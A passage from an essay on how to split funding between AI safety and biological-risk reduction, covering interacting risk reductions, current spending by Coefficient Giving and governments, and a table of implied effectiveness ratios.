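Measures can also make one another less valuable. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and the observatory would halve the second. Either would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points on its own, but whichever came second would lower it by only 0.25. An assessor who added the two separate benefits would expect the risk to disappear,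 but a quarter of it would remain.

### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving provides most AI safety grants, and government support has been small and uneven. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023, and Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the US government was cutting its spending on AI risk while keeping its asteroid budget. Governments provide most of the money for work on biological risks.

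The R × k rule can also be used in reverse to find the values of k that would justify current spending. The table uses the risks from the worked comparison. It compares this year's AI safety grants with either the $1 billion a year spent on the worst biological risks or the $27 billion US biodefence budget.

| Annual risk from AI and biology | Yearly spending on AI and biology | When this split would be best |
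|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0.9 in 10,000 | $1.8 billion and $1 billion | Biology's k is 3.7 times AI's |
| 6 and 9 in 10,000 | $1.8 billion and $1 billion | AI's k is 2.7 times biology's |
| 6 and 0.9 in 10,000 | $1.8 billion and $27 billion | Biology's k is 100 times AI's |

The last row exaggerates the imbalance, because US biodefence also covers natural epidemics and the AI figure counts only grants. Even so, someone who accepts the risk estimates in the first row and thinks money is about equally effective in both fields should want more of any new money to go to AI.

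If the world spends too little on one of the two risks, a small foundation should give its whole budget to that risk rather than copy the ideal split. A budget of $10 million, for example, is too small to change which risk an extra dollar would reduce more. Coefficient Giving is large enough to change that. If it stopped funding AI safety, total grants to the field would fall by more than half, and the next dollar from anyone else would do at least twice as much good.
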